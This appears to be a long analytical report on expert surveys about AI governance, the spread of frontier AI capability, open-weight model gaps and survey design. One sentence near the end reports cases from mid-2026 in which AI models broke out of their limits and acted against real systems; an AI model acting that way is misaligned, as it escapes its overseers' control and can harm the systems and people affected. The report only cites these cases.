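The European Delphi suggests that if the UN does decline, some cooperation on AI might still happen in other forums. Ojanen and colleagues asked experts to rate how important various forums could be. Technical standards bodies and international agreements outside the UN, such as those of the Council of Europe and the OECD, both averaged about 3.6 out of 5. Cooperation through the UN scored considerably lower, and several experts doubted that the UN could act quickly enough.

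### Governments that act alone

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a much more specific question, about when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave such a restriction a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50 percent by 2030. Unlike most of the figures above, these are probabilities, not shares of respondents.

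Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also mentioned powers under the EU's AI Act due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought voluntary restraint by companies would make government action less necessary. They added that governments usually regulate how people use a technology and rarely block its publication.

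In the European Delphi two years earlier, few experts thought it likely that governments would severely restrict larger models within a few years. The LEAP panel may be more open to the idea because AI had advanced so much since then. But the LEAP event is also much easier to satisfy, since it requires only one government to restrict one system.

LEAP's forecast is compatible with CFR's. If Washington blocked a model that Beijing would have allowed, governance would be more fragmented by CFR's definition, even though a government had acted. A low coherence score is therefore a bad measure of how much governments will do. The two surveys had different respondents, so they can't show that the same people expect both outcomes.

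### Does fragmentation mean failure?

Political scientists use the term *regime complex* for a set of partly overlapping institutions that deal with the same problem, with no single authority above them. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that a regime complex could serve climate policy better than any comprehensive treaty governments were likely to accept. Willing countries can move ahead without waiting for the most reluctant one, institutions can try different rules and learn from the results, and if one institution stalls, the others can continue.

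A company that wants to sell in a large market has to follow its rules, and may apply them everywhere to avoid making a separate product for each country. With European law, this is called the Brussels effect. The experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues were divided on whether it would spread the EU's AI rules.

Countries with different laws can also share evidence. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025 whose members include researchers from the United States and China. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's purpose as giving governments a common evidence base. The panel doesn't make rules, so it wouldn't raise a strict coherence score. But regulators who accept the same evidence about a danger are more likely to adopt compatible safeguards.

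Critics of regime complexes reply that companies and governments can choose the forum with the weakest rules. Overlapping bodies may also duplicate some tasks and leave others undone because each assumes another is responsible. These drawbacks matter more for some problems than others. Poor rules on AI in hiring mostly harm job applicants in the country that has them. But if a country lets a developer publish a model that helps people make biological weapons, strict rules elsewhere offer limited protection, since anyone can copy the model across borders. Separate systems can probably handle the first problem reasonably well, but the second requires every country that can build such a model to follow at least some minimum rules.

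IST's respondents appear to have more confidence in measures that don't depend on other countries. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how effective various approaches would be against catastrophic AI risks, 79 percent rated testing and evaluation highly and 74 percent said the same of technical safeguards. (Another passage of the report gives 74 and 69 percent, perhaps because it includes people who answered "unsure".) International coordination came last, at 44 percent, with opinions spread across the scale. A government can require testing without a treaty, so fragmentation may worry these practitioners less than it worries people who see international rules as the main defence. The low rating for coordination could also reflect doubt that countries will coordinate, rather than doubt that coordination would work.

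CFR's slider can't settle the argument because its fragmented end describes national frameworks that are both separate and "competing". Respondents who expected separate but compatible frameworks had no obvious place on it, and some of them may be among the 80 percent.

CFR also asked its respondents to rank the four futures from most stabilising to most destabilising, but Brandt and Segal don't report the ranking in their text. It is more direct evidence of how dangerous respondents think fragmentation is, because two of the futures have fragmented governance. If respondents put both at the destabilising end, they regard fragmentation as dangerous whether few or many actors can build frontier AI. If they put only one there, the distribution of capability matters to them as well.

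## What they expect about who will be able to build frontier AI

CFR's respondents broadly agreed about rules but split over whether the ability to build frontier AI will be concentrated or diffused. On the slider, 46 percent chose the concentrated half and 54 percent the diffused half, with only 10 percent between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal say one possible reason for the split is that respondents understood diffusion differently, and CFR's question can easily be read in different ways.

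### How many expect dozens of builders

Brandt and Segal say the 54 percent foresee diffusion to "dozens of states and nonstate actors", but that group includes everyone who set the slider past the middle, not only those who set it near the end labelled "dozens".

Suppose again that 0 stands for three builders and 100 for thirty-six. The smallest number that "dozens" can reasonably mean is 24, which falls at 64 if each additional builder moves the slider by the same amount, and at 84 if each doubling moves it by the same amount. In the first case, the published claim may be only slightly too high, since roughly 49 percent of respondents scored above 60 if the 10 percent near the middle divided evenly. In the second, it could be far too high, because even a respondent at 70 expects only 17 builders.

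The description of the other group has the same problem. Brandt and Segal write that 46 percent expect two to three actors, but a score of 40 corresponds to 16 builders on the first reading and 8 on the second. Even the median of 33 among respondents aged 35 to 49 corresponds to 14 or 7 builders. A safer description is that 46 percent lean towards few builders and 54 percent towards many.

### Two countries or several companies

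Whether the "actors" on the slider are countries or companies already matters in 2026. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar". In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of computing power for training and running AI models, and China had 15 percent. Chatham House, a British think tank, also places the two countries "firmly in the lead". But the three companies Segal names as the largest sources of AI innovation, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are all American.

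Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. These are some of the strongest models on its list from May 2026:

| Company | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
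| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 |

Whether China is at the frontier depends on how close to the top score a model has to be to count. If the limit is 5 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, four of these companies qualify, all of them American. A limit of 8 points adds Moonshot, and a limit of 10 includes all seven. The scores are also uncertain, and Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro (about 156 to 167) overlaps with its range for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159). Newer models have since replaced several of these models, and by November 2026 the top two on the index were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

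The left end of CFR's slider, "2-3 actors", therefore describes the present only if the actors are countries. Brandt and Segal seem to have had countries in mind when they described the concentrated outcome as "continued concentration". Someone who counted companies and expected no change would have had to move the slider to the right. Seven companies would fall at 12 or 34 on the slider, depending on how its values are spaced.

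### Cheaper copies and a moving frontier

Experts can also disagree about what level of capability builders must reach. A *fixed* level, such as that of the best model of 2026, becomes cheaper to reach every year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary a lot by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

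Those are mostly costs of *using* a model, whereas CFR asked who could build one. Building a model of a given capability is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train one falls about sixfold each year. If a model took $1 billion of computing power in 2026 and the price of computing stayed the same, an equally capable one would take less than $5 million in 2029, which hundreds of companies could afford.

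A pair of models from Epoch's list illustrates the trend. xAI, an American company, released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch estimates that training it took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out six months later with about the same capability score, and its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 80 times fewer. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, so one pair of models can't establish a rate. Kimi K2.5 was also not at the frontier when it appeared, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro the month before, with a score 6 points higher.

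Competing at the frontier of AI is getting more expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this pays for serving customers, so it isn't the cost of building one model, but a newcomer would still need facilities on a similar scale. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Even China has trouble keeping up. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

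Respondents who missed CFR's note on the moving frontier could therefore be almost certain that there would be dozens of builders by 2035. Those who followed it had to forecast whether newcomers would catch up, which is much harder.

Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman separate two parts of that forecast. Their framework, as summarised by Observatorio Global UDLAP, treats the speed of AI progress and the ease of copying breakthroughs as independent questions. Fast progress could produce many frontier builders if breakthroughs are easy to copy, but would probably produce very few if they are difficult to copy. CFR's slider records only the combined result, so it can't show which part an expert was unsure about.

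### The same picture of 2035 at both ends of the slider

Two experts could both expect that in 2035 three companies, two American and one Chinese, will have the best AI systems, and that thirty other companies will build systems about a year behind them. The 33 companies would come from fifteen countries.

| What the expert counts | Number | Score if each builder counts equally | Score if each doubling counts equally |
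|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with the best systems | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Companies with the best systems | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Countries no more than about a year behind | 15 | 36 | 65 |
| Companies no more than about a year behind | 33 | 91 | 96 |

Two experts could agree on all the facts and still answer 0 and 96. An expert who counts countries within a year of the frontier could answer above or below the midpoint, depending only on how she interprets the unlabelled part of the scale.

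A survey designer could remove most of this ambiguity by specifying whether to count countries or companies and how far behind the frontier they can be. For example, the survey could ask, "At the end of 2035, how many countries will have at least one company that has independently built a model no more than six months behind the best in the world?" A second question could ask for the number of companies. Typing two numbers takes hardly longer than dragging a slider, and an expert who expects thirty companies in two countries could report both.

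### How far behind the leaders the followers are

The six-month limit in that question matters because the strongest followers are already only about six months behind. The best evidence comes from *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the weights, or internal numerical settings, so that anyone can download and run the models. Most of the leading American companies keep their best models *closed*, meaning the weights are private.

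Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as the number of months since a closed model reached the same level. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap in cyber capabilities, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks the gap on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

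| Source | Date | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Mid-2026 | General capability | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
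| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

Three to seven months is a reasonable summary of the gap between open and closed models in 2026, though it varies by test. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow cyber tasks, but only one from seven months earlier on longer exercises. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they can see, so the larger figure may be more accurate.

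The comparison also omits systems that companies have not released. Epoch's list includes an unreleased Google system for mathematical research, but without an overall score. A lab that holds back its best model for six months will look closer to the labs behind it than it is.

A gap measured in months also doesn't show how serious the difference is. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. If AI progress speeds up, a follower could stay four months behind while the practical difference grows.

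Both of CFR's camps could use this evidence. People who expect diffusion can point out that no company has kept a large lead for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. People who expect concentration can reply that the followers never fully catch up. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

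The evidence gives weaker support to the right end of CFR's slider, which requires dozens of *independent* builders. Moonshot, Z.ai and a few other Chinese companies account for most of the open-weight models near the frontier. A person in Kenya who downloads one can run and adapt it but can't train its successor. Some followers may also depend on the leaders, since a developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a shortcut called distillation. If the leaders stopped publishing models, those followers might fall further behind.

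### Duopoly, near-peers or multipolarity

CFR also asked, "Which best describes the frontier AI landscape most likely by 2035?" Respondents chose from six options:

- a US-China duopoly, far ahead of everyone else
- a US-China duopoly with several near-peer states
- genuine multipolarity, with five or more actors at or near the frontier
- US dominance, with China significantly behind
- Chinese dominance, with the United States significantly behind
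- another outcome

CFR names countries in most of these options, so the question is less ambiguous than the slider. But Brandt and Segal don't give the result in their text.

The options also overlap. If the United States and China lead and three other countries are close behind, an expert could call this a duopoly with several near-peers or five actors "at or near the frontier". On the slider, five actors belong at 6 or 21, well within the half that Brandt and Segal describe as two to three actors. An expert could therefore choose "genuine multipolarity" from these options and still count among the 46 percent who expect concentration.

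CFR could find out what respondents were counting by comparing each person's answers to the two questions. Someone who put the slider at 90 and also chose a duopoly far ahead of everyone else was probably counting companies. If many of the 54 percent answered this way, much of the apparent disagreement about capability would disappear.

The Atlantic Council asked which country or bloc would lead in technological innovation in 2036. Aylward and colleagues report that 47 percent chose the United States, 44 percent China and 5 percent the European Union. The American lead was about 13 people out of 447, so a slightly different group of respondents could have reversed it.

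The combined 91 percent reflects which country respondents expect to lead in technological innovation, so it is not a forecast of a duopoly in frontier AI. A respondent who expects forty countries to build frontier systems can still name one leader. Technological innovation also includes batteries, medicines and robots, so a respondent might put China ahead in those and the United States ahead in AI.

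Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that Americans were three times as likely to say that China was more advanced in developing AI as to say that the United States was, though many were unsure. The capability scores put the United States ahead, at least for the strongest models. Pew asked about the present, while the Atlantic Council asked experts about 2036, so the two surveys can't show that experts and the public expect different leaders in 2036.

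### Who gains money and power

Even if many organisations learn to build frontier AI, most of the benefits may go to a few. CFR asked about money and power separately.

| What CFR asked | Result |
|---|---|
| "How do you expect AI-driven productivity gains to be distributed globally by 2035?" | 68% chose advanced economies or a small number of private actors |
| Will non-state actors have more or less leverage relative to states by 2035 as a result of AI? | 75% expect them to gain leverage |
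| Which type of non-state actor will gain the most leverage from AI? | Nearly 70% chose frontier labs and large technology firms |

Brandt and Segal's full results give a second figure on productivity, with "a little more than 50 percent" expecting the gains to go to a few in the most developed economies. This is probably the share for the advanced-economies option alone, which would leave about 17 percent for private actors. But "in the hands of a few" sounds more like the private-actors option, so this reading is uncertain.

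If the people who answered this question split on capability in the same way as the whole sample, at least 22 percent of them must expect capability to spread and the gains to be concentrated (54 + 68 − 100). These expectations are compatible, since forty countries might train excellent models while American companies keep the best-paying customers. The new builders might also all be in rich countries.

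In their takeaways, Brandt and Segal write that almost 70 percent of respondents believe frontier labs "will be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035". But CFR had asked who would *gain* the most leverage, and a fast-growing company can gain more than any other without becoming the most powerful. The option also included large technology firms, so a respondent thinking of Amazon or a chip maker would have chosen it too.

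Everyone who reached this question had to answer it, including people who expected non-state actors to gain nothing. The share who expect both that non-state actors will gain leverage and that labs and technology firms will gain the most must be between about 45 and 70 percent. That is still a large group. The other options were armed groups, criminal networks and civil society, which have much less money to spend on AI.

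There are good reasons to expect labs to become more influential. Segal reports that US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. Labs also understand their own models better than regulators do. Brandt and Segal add that the heads of several AI companies joined world leaders at the Group of Seven summit in June 2026, and treat this as a sign that the forecasts are already coming true. Their attendance is fairly weak evidence of a shift in power, however, because governments have long consulted the heads of important industries.

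Governments can also overrule the labs. That same month, the US government ended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Earlier, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal argues that the Communist Party clearly controls China's technology companies. CFR asked for one answer about non-state actors everywhere, so an expert thinking of American companies and another thinking of Chinese ones could reasonably disagree.

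### Does the Global South need a different kind of AI?

CFR's most questionable published claim about capability concerns poorer countries. According to Brandt and Segal, 64 percent say that meaningful benefits from AI for the Global South would require "a fundamental shift in how AI is built", away from models that need enormous amounts of data, energy and computing power.

The questionnaire had no such option. CFR asked what the most likely mechanism would be *if* new development paths emerged for the Global South, and offered four answers:

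- "AI becomes a general-purpose technology accessible at low cost, enabling leapfrogging"
- emerging economies play the major AI powers off against each other to get better terms
- advanced economies and labs deliberately share the benefits
- Global South actors build significant AI infrastructure of their own

The 64 percent almost certainly chose the low-cost option, since none of the others resembles the published description. Leapfrogging means skipping a stage of development, as many countries did when they adopted mobile phones without first building a full landline network. The option is about the price of using AI, not how anyone builds it.

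Cheap access doesn't require a fundamental shift. A company can spend billions of dollars training a model, then sell access for a fraction of a cent per answer, and the cost of a given level of performance is already falling quickly under the existing approach. Some respondents may well have been imagining small models that run on phones, as Brandt and Segal suggest in the full results. Others may have expected today's methods to keep getting cheaper, and the question doesn't distinguish between these two groups.

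The published claim also presents the most likely route as a necessary one. Respondents who chose the low-cost option as most likely may still think other routes are possible. Because the question is conditional, someone who thinks the Global South will gain almost nothing from AI could still have chosen that option.

The difference affects how a government would use the result. If poorer countries can benefit only from a new kind of AI, a development agency might fund research into models that need less data and energy. If they mainly need cheap access, the same money might be better spent on reliable electricity, internet connections and software in local languages. CFR's answers support the second plan more, and it could work even if only two countries can build frontier AI.

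## What they say would change the outcome

CFR listed seven events and asked respondents to rate how much each would "shift your estimates" of capability and governance in 2035 if it happened within three years. About 356 people completed this part of the survey.

| Event | Capability | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation of a leading AI lab | More than 60% expect concentration | No figure in the text |
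| Serious AI accident | More than 60% expect concentration | More than 70% expect coherence; 9% expect little effect |
| Open-source release that matches the frontier | More than 65% expect diffusion | No figure in the text |
| Global South computing coalition | More than 65% expect diffusion | No figure in the text |
| US-China conflict or acute crisis | 53% expect concentration | 53% expect fragmentation |
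| Binding treaty | 43% expect concentration | More than 70% expect coherence |
| Large protests against AI | 22% expect concentration, 25% diffusion and 54% little effect | 44% expect coherence; 35% expect little effect |

Brandt and Segal give some pairs of events a single figure, which presumably applies to each event separately.

On each axis, most respondents said an accident would shift the outcome, and most said the same of a US-China conflict. At least 30 percent must have expected an accident to bring both concentration and coherence (60 + 70 − 100), which points towards the future CFR calls Regulated Bipolarity. A conflict points towards Contested Hegemony, but the minimum share who must have expected both of those shifts is only 6 percent. CFR could calculate the actual overlaps from the individual answers.

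Brandt and Segal found it somewhat unexpected that a conflict would concentrate capability, because Washington and Beijing already compete fiercely. They suggest that both governments would invest more and protect their advances more closely. It is at least as surprising that only 53 percent expected a conflict to fragment governance. Some of the others may have been thinking of a crisis that frightens both sides into an agreement. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

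Others may have already put governance near the fragmented end of the slider, which left them little room to move it further. Respondents may also give a low rating to an event they expect, because someone who is almost sure that a serious accident will happen by 2029 has already allowed for it in her forecast. An answer of "little effect" can therefore mean that the event is unimportant, that the respondent already expects it, or that the forecast is already extreme.

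The treaty result on governance is the least informative in the table, because a binding treaty makes governance more coherent almost by definition. The respondents who didn't expect more coherence are more interesting. They may have imagined a treaty among a few minor powers, or one that never takes effect. The UN General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, and it is still not in force.

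### Causes and clues

An event can change a forecast because it affects the outcome or because it is evidence of what the outcome will be. A falling barometer is a reason to forecast a higher chance of rain, but holding its needle up wouldn't prevent the rain.

Nationalisation could reduce the number of companies able to build frontier AI. Suppose an expert expects there to be twelve in 2035. She expects four to be start-ups founded by researchers who leave one leading lab, and three to rely on research that the lab publishes. The government then takes over the lab, classifies its research and stops its staff from joining rivals. This prevents those seven companies from reaching the frontier, so the expert lowers her forecast to five.

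An open-source release could work purely as a clue. Suppose another expert gives even odds that frontier methods are easy to copy. His other estimates, which are also invented, depend on whether they are:

| | If methods are easy to copy | If they are hard to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an open-source release that matches the frontier within three years | 60% | 15% |
| Chance of dozens of frontier builders by 2035 | 70% | 10% |

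Assume, for simplicity, that the release itself doesn't help anyone build a model. His forecast still changes when he hears about it:

- **Chance of dozens of builders before the release:** 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40 percent
- **Chance that methods are easy to copy, given the release:** (0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 80 percent
- **Chance of dozens of builders after the release:** 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58 percent

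The release raises his forecast by 18 points without causing anything. If his government had banned open-source releases in advance, his forecast would have stayed at 40 percent, because a ban wouldn't make the methods harder to copy.

A real release would probably do some of both, since other developers could study the model and build on it. CFR asked for one rating of the total shift, so its results can't show how much of it respondents attributed to each.

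The same problem affects the answers of the 43 percent who expected a treaty to concentrate capability, a result Brandt and Segal call surprising. They suggest that respondents were thinking of Cold War arms control and assumed a treaty would limit the number of builders. But a treaty would also be easier to negotiate if only two or three governments had anything to give up, so an expert who learned that one had been adopted might conclude that capability was already concentrated. The difference matters to a government that wants fewer frontier builders, because signing a treaty would help only if the first explanation is right.

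### Is an accident the most likely trigger?

CFR asked what a serious accident would do if it happened, and more than 70 percent of respondents answered that it would make governance more coherent. In their takeaways, Brandt and Segal call such an accident "the most likely trigger for change" and wrongly attribute that view to these respondents.

A treaty also passed 70 percent, and two events couldn't both have done so if each respondent had named one most likely trigger. The claim is also wrong because an event that would have a large effect isn't necessarily likely to happen.

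The error matters because Brandt and Segal go on to conclude that things will get worse before they get better, which the event table doesn't support. Respondents didn't say that an accident was coming, and 44 percent thought protests could make governance more coherent without one. Seventy percent expected an accident to make governance more coherent and 9 percent expected it to have little effect. That leaves up to a fifth who may have thought it would fragment governance further, perhaps because countries would shut out one another's models.

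In another CFR survey, *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025), about 620 officials, academics and other specialists separately rated the likelihood and impact of thirty possible conflicts and crises. They rated both a severe crisis over Taiwan and an armed confrontation in the South China Sea as high impact. But they gave the Taiwan crisis an even chance of occurring in 2026 and rated the South China Sea confrontation as improbable, so the confrontation received a lower priority.

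They also gave an even chance to a highly disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack on critical US infrastructure. CFR's AI survey includes no estimate of how likely a serious accident is anywhere in the world within three years. This estimate comes close, but it covers a narrower event, an attack on one country within one year. It may also be too high, since the experts gave 28 of the 30 events at least an even chance within the year, on a scale with only three levels.

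The Atlantic Council's survey included a direct question about triggers. More than 40 percent of its respondents expected another world war within ten years. When asked where it would probably start, 43 percent of that group chose Taiwan or the East and South China Seas, 25 percent Eastern Europe and 13 percent the Middle East, according to Aylward and colleagues. Each person picked one place, so these shares show which trigger the group considered most likely. But they describe only the people who expected a war, and the 43 percent is about 17 percent of all respondents.

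### Asking for the event and both outcomes

A better set of questions would ask how likely the event is, how likely the outcome is if the event happens, and how likely the outcome is if it doesn't. The event must not guarantee the outcome by definition. One possible outcome is that foreign or international inspectors will have examined AI developers or data centres in both the United States and China by the end of 2035.

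Here are invented answers from one expert about two events:

| | Serious accident by mid-2029 | Binding treaty adopted by mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 25% | 5% |
| Chance of inspections if it happens | 22% | 67% |
| Chance of inspections if it doesn't | 6% | 7% |

Her overall forecast for inspections is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by the chance of each:

- **Using the accident:** 0.25 × 22 + 0.75 × 6 = 10 percent
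- **Using the treaty:** 0.05 × 67 + 0.95 × 7 = 10 percent

On a scale like CFR's, she would give the treaty the higher rating, because it raises the chance of inspections by 60 points and the accident raises it by only 16. But the accident is five times as likely. Assuming that both effects are causal, ruling out the accident would lower her overall forecast from 10 to 6 percent, while ruling out the treaty would lower it only to 7. (The 4 points and the 3 points can't be added together, because an accident might lead to a treaty.)

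Suppose a second expert agrees about the effects of an accident but gives it only a 5 percent chance. The possibility of an accident would then add 0.8 of a point to his forecast. Both experts would choose the same rating in CFR's table, so readers can't tell from the effect ratings which trigger is most likely.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more elaborate version of this method in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates of the extinction risk.

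The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster can expect to learn from the answer. An event that would transform a forecast scores low if it almost certainly won't happen, because the forecaster will probably learn very little. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Even so, the highest-scoring question in the comparison, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, reached only 6 percent of the maximum score. The exact ranking is tentative because there were only eight forecasters, but the low scores suggest that no single answer can be expected to resolve much of their uncertainty.

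McCaslin and colleagues also defined their events far more precisely than CFR did. In one question, an AI system would meet the threshold if it prevented at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. CFR's "serious AI-related accident or security incident" has no threshold. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several cases from July and August 2026 in which AI models broke out of their limits and acted against real systems. CFR's respondents could reasonably disagree about whether any of these cases count.

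Probabilities also allow a consistency check that ratings don't. The overall forecast must lie between the forecasts with and without the event. If someone answers 22 percent with an accident, 6 percent without one, and 30 percent overall, the survey software can flag the contradiction.

Surveys should ask the overall question first, because vivid causes can distort people's judgment. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often judge two events happening together to be more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay, describes their 1982 experiment with 115 professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave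 higher estimates. CFR put its sliders before the list of events, so the list couldn't influence the main forecasts.

The main drawback is length, since covering seven events and two outcomes would take 35 numbers from each respondent, compared with the 14 ratings CFR collected. If CFR asked each person about three randomly chosen events, it would need 15 numbers per person and would still get about 150 sets of answers for each event.

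### AI and the risk of war

CFR also asked the reverse question, how AI affects conflict. Brandt and Segal report that respondents believe putting AI into military systems makes great-power conflict more likely, but they give no percentage in the text. They list reasons such as loss of control over autonomous systems, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions. Those reasons closely resemble the options in a separate question that asked respondents to rank four sources of escalation risk. Someone who thinks AI makes conflict less likely could still have ranked them, so the ranking alone doesn't show why respondents expect more conflict.

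IST published fuller results on the United States and China:

- 54 percent said AI would increase the risk of escalation between them.
- 7 percent said AI would reduce it.
- 27 percent were uncertain.
- 12 percent chose "Other", and most of them said the effect would depend on matters such as how the two countries use AI and which of them is ahead.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how AI would reshape conflict. Only 23 percent chose new great-power conflict; 32 percent were unsure, 19 percent expected more frequent regional conflicts, and 15 percent expected no significant change. These answers are compatible with the 54 percent, because a risk can grow and still be small.

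The practitioners' other answers suggest how escalation might happen. Sixty-two percent listed AI speeding up military decisions beyond human command among their top three concerns about military AI. Those who answered the nuclear section worried most about mistaken AI recommendations and about people trusting them too readily. An officer with four minutes to judge a warning may well accept a false alarm from a system that is usually right. But AI could also reduce the danger by recognising a false alarm that a tired officer would miss. Several respondents thought the clearest nuclear benefit of AI was in verifying treaties.

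These are all judgments about cause and effect, and "more or less" questions are a poor way to collect them. In a 2017 poll, 29 percent of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct made them *more* likely to support Roy Moore, a candidate for the US Senate. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that such respondents mean that they support the candidate anyway. In their experiments, respondents exaggerated the change much less if they could first state their overall opinion.

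This is probably not a serious problem for CFR's event table, since respondents had just given their overall forecasts on the sliders. More than 80 percent of them expected fragmented governance, yet more than 70 percent said an accident would make it more coherent, so most were clearly describing a change. The problem is more likely to affect the questions about war, because neither CFR nor IST appears to have asked first how likely a war is. A respondent who expects one may have answered that AI makes it more likely.

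The answers also don't show how large an effect each expert expects. One expert may think AI raises the chance of a US-China war by 2035 from 5 to 5.5 percent, and another may think it goes from 5 to 15 percent. Both would choose "more likely", although only the second has a strong reason to make military AI a priority in diplomacy.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking about each situation separately, but warn that people can still misjudge how they would answer in a situation they haven't experienced. A survey on military AI could ask how likely US and Chinese forces are to fire on each other by the end of 2035 if both countries use AI to assess missile warnings from 2030, and then how likely this is if neither does. The respondents who chose "Other" in the IST survey could answer these questions more easily, because they specify a particular use of AI and apply it to both countries.

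Even then, AI might not be the cause of the difference. Governments that fear a war are more likely to rush such systems into service, so their use would partly reflect relations that were already bad. The survey should therefore explain why neither country has the system in the second case. A technical fault that delayed both programmes would be a better explanation than a joint ban, because two governments that can agree on a ban are probably less likely to fight anyway.

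## Reading disagreement among the experts

The ratings for CFR's seven events show how respondents would revise their forecasts, but not why those forecasts differ. Forecasts about capability differ a great deal. That spread could come from two camps with opposite beliefs, or from people who hold similar beliefs and are all unsure.

### When an average describes nobody

Suppose two groups of ten experts answer the capability question, with 0 for a few builders and 100 for dozens:

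- **Group A:** 8, 12, 15, 20, 25, 78, 82, 85, 88, 92
- **Group B:** 42, 45, 47, 49, 50, 51, 52, 54, 56, 59

| Summary | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Median | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| Quartiles (25th and 75th percentiles) | 15 and 85 | 47 and 54 |
| Share between 40 and 60 | 0% | 100% |

The mean describes everyone in group B fairly well, but nobody in group A gave a score within 25 points of it.

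The median has another weakness when answers form two clusters, because one person's change of answer can shift it a long way. If the person in group A who chose 25 switches to 75, the mean rises by 5 points but the median rises from 51.5 to 76.5. A journalist who saw only the medians could report a dramatic change in expert opinion, although nine of the ten experts hadn't changed their answers.

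CFR's capability scores have the same problem. If the 10 percent near the middle split evenly around 50, the median is about 58 on the original slider, in the range respondents chose least. Brandt and Segal sensibly report this result as shares of respondents instead of an average.

Quartiles are better than an average but can still mislead, because scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have quartiles of 25 and 75, not very different from group A's. A histogram is the best summary because it lets readers see the clusters. If there is room for only one sentence, it should give the share in each cluster, the median of each and the share in between. For group A, that would be "half near 15, half near 85, and nobody between 40 and 60". CFR's text gives the shares but not the medians of the two clusters, so readers know how many people chose each side but not how far their scores were from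 the middle.

### Why CFR's respondents may have split

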